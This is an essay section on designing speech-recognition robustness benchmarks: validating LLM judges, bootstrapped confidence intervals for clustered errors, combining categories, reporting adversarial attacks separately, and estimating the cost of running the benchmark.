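The judge is the weak point of HER. Atwany and colleagues checked it on 500 outputs, all with WERs above 60%. Two people agreed on 71% of the labels, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person on 60%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 agreed on 78%, so a second language model used as a check could repeat the first one's mistakes. The test also shows little about how well the judge detects a small but serious change in an otherwise accurate transcript, such as "can" becoming "can't".

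The judge also receives only text, so it can misclassify an error in the reference transcript as a hallucination. In mixed-language speech, recognisers sometimes write English words as similar-sounding but meaningless Chinese ones, which a judge could classify as invented text. This might partly explain Nova 2's high HER.

A benchmark should publish the judge's exact version and instructions, and have people check a sample from each condition. It should also count failures that a simple program can detect, such as empty transcripts, endless repetition and refusals. In one WildASR example, a system responded to the word "Yeah" by apologizing that it couldn't listen to audio files.

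Measuring these failures separately can reveal improvements that WER understates. On NOIZEUS and VOiCES, Xie and colleagues' training cut Qwen3-ASR's WER by about a fifth, but it cut the score for missed content, as rated by their language-model judge, by more than half, from 14.2 to 5.9.

### Small groups and uncertain differences

Each result needs a confidence interval, especially for small groups. Speech Robust Bench has 640 accented English clips, or some 5,800 words at about nine words per clip. With a WER of 6%, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.6 percentage points if every error were independent. For the quarter of clips with South Asian accents, it would be about ±1.2 points. The true margins are larger because errors cluster by speaker.

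The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two recognisers by repeatedly resampling the test set. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, adapt it to clustered errors:

1. Group the clips by speaker or conversation.
2. Draw the same number of groups at random, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate both recognisers' WERs on the drawn clips and subtract one from the other.
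4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

On AMI meetings, one recogniser's WER was 1.80 points lower than another's. Resampling individual utterances gave an interval of 1.67 to 1.94 points for this difference, while resampling groups of utterances gave an interval about twice as wide, 1.51 to 2.09. In a simulation with 30 strongly related utterances per group, the intervals from resampling individual utterances contained the true difference only 41% of the time instead of the intended 95%, while those from resampling groups contained it 96% of the time.

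Perturbation suites particularly need this correction. The 280,000 altered LibriSpeech recordings come from only 40 speakers, so all versions of a speaker's recordings should stay in the same group. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes how software can estimate the groups first if a dataset has no speaker labels.

Calculating a confidence interval takes little compute, but the result is unreliable when a test set has too few speakers. TED-LIUM's test set has 16 and CHiME-6's has eight, and neither is enough. Benchmark designers should therefore prioritize adding speakers over adding clips.

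A single bad output can also distort the error rate on some of the smallest sets. WildASR's 255 short Korean utterances have at most five characters each, so fewer than 1,300 in total. One transcript with 500 extra characters would raise the overall error rate by at least 39 percentage points. Reporting the error rate with and without the largest outlier would show this effect.

Testing many conditions also produces false positives. If two recognisers were equally good in all 114 of Speech Robust Bench's scenarios, about six comparisons would still look significant at the 95% level by chance. The benchmark should correct for this or treat isolated differences as leads for further testing. Most of the top systems may then be tied, which developers may dislike, but the data often can't support a finer ranking.

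### Combining categories without hiding failures

A benchmark's main results should be the WER and its increase over clean speech (WERD) for each category. An overall score can follow, since most people want one number and someone else will probably calculate one if the benchmark doesn't. The score's weights and the recogniser's worst category should appear beside it. The score should use plain WER, because NWERD's sound-quality weights can change the ranking.

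On the real recordings in Voices-in-the-Wild-Bench, removing the noise category reverses the order of two models. Averaged over all eight categories, GPT-4o-transcribe has an error rate of 8.0% and Kimi-Audio 10.5%. Without noise, the averages are 7.2% and 7.0%. The full average is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them to transcribe quiet studio interviews.

A benchmark can show whether its ranking of systems depends on any one category by recalculating the ranking with each category left out in turn. If the order changes, the benchmark should report which category's removal changed it. The recalculation takes seconds once the results exist. Users should also be able to set their own category weights, such as 80% phone calls and 20% meetings.

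A high weight doesn't guarantee that a system is usable, so users may also need minimum standards. A hospital could first exclude every recogniser whose HER on medical speech exceeds its limit, then compare the rest by average WER. These limits are a matter of judgement and will differ between users, so the benchmark should report the results without setting a single pass mark.

### Attacks in their own table

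A benchmark should report results for adversarial attacks separately from other results, because the error rate under attack depends on how hard the attacker searched for a failure. The table should state the type of attack, how much noise it could add, what the attacker knew about the model and how much computing time the search took. It should also list open and closed systems separately, because some attacks can't be run on closed systems.

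Running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each recording estimates the worst case better than averaging the results. A benchmark should also report the hallucination error rate (HER), the share of transcripts that contain invented content, alongside WER. On Atwany and colleagues' adversarial recordings, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 33.3% but an HER of 49.8%.

Adversarial attacks are the most time-consuming part of the benchmark to repeat. One attack at four noise levels on all 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings requires 10,480 searches for each new model. At an assumed one minute per search, that is about 175 hours on one graphics processor. A fixed sample of a few hundred recordings would be more practical and leave time for several attacks.

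A buyer who looks only at the main ranking could miss a separate table of attack results, which matters for services such as voice banking. Including attacks in the average would not solve this, because good results in ordinary noise could still hide a serious vulnerability.

### What it would cost to run

The public Speech Robust Bench files from mshah1 include about 107 versions of each of 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings. The original recordings last 5.4 hours, so the versions add up to nearly 580 hours of audio. Slowing some versions down and speeding others up changes the total by only about seven hours.

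At the speeds reported on the Open ASR Leaderboard, Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 could transcribe this audio in about ten minutes and Canary Qwen 2.5B in about 83 minutes. A model that runs at ten times real time would need 58 hours. A commercial service would charge about $175, assuming a price of $0.30 per hour of audio.

Adding languages multiplies the cost. The 234,000 Spanish rows contain about 980 hours of audio, based on the average length of the originals. If the French and German clips are equally long, the four languages together have about 4,000 hours, which would cost about $1,200 at the same price. A company could easily afford that, but a student comparing ten commercial systems might not.

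Recording and checking new speech would probably cost much more than transcribing it. At one minute each, the 15,000 transcripts in the listening test would take 250 hours. Children's speech, overlapping conversation and local phone calls would also require speakers, consent and careful reference transcripts, but every developer could then reuse the recordings and transcripts.

A smaller version could use a quarter of the LibriSpeech recordings, reducing the audio to about 145 hours. It should keep all 40 speakers and use fewer clips from each. The margin of error would double if clips were independent, but it would grow by less because errors cluster by speaker. Developers could use this version during training and run the full benchmark before a release.
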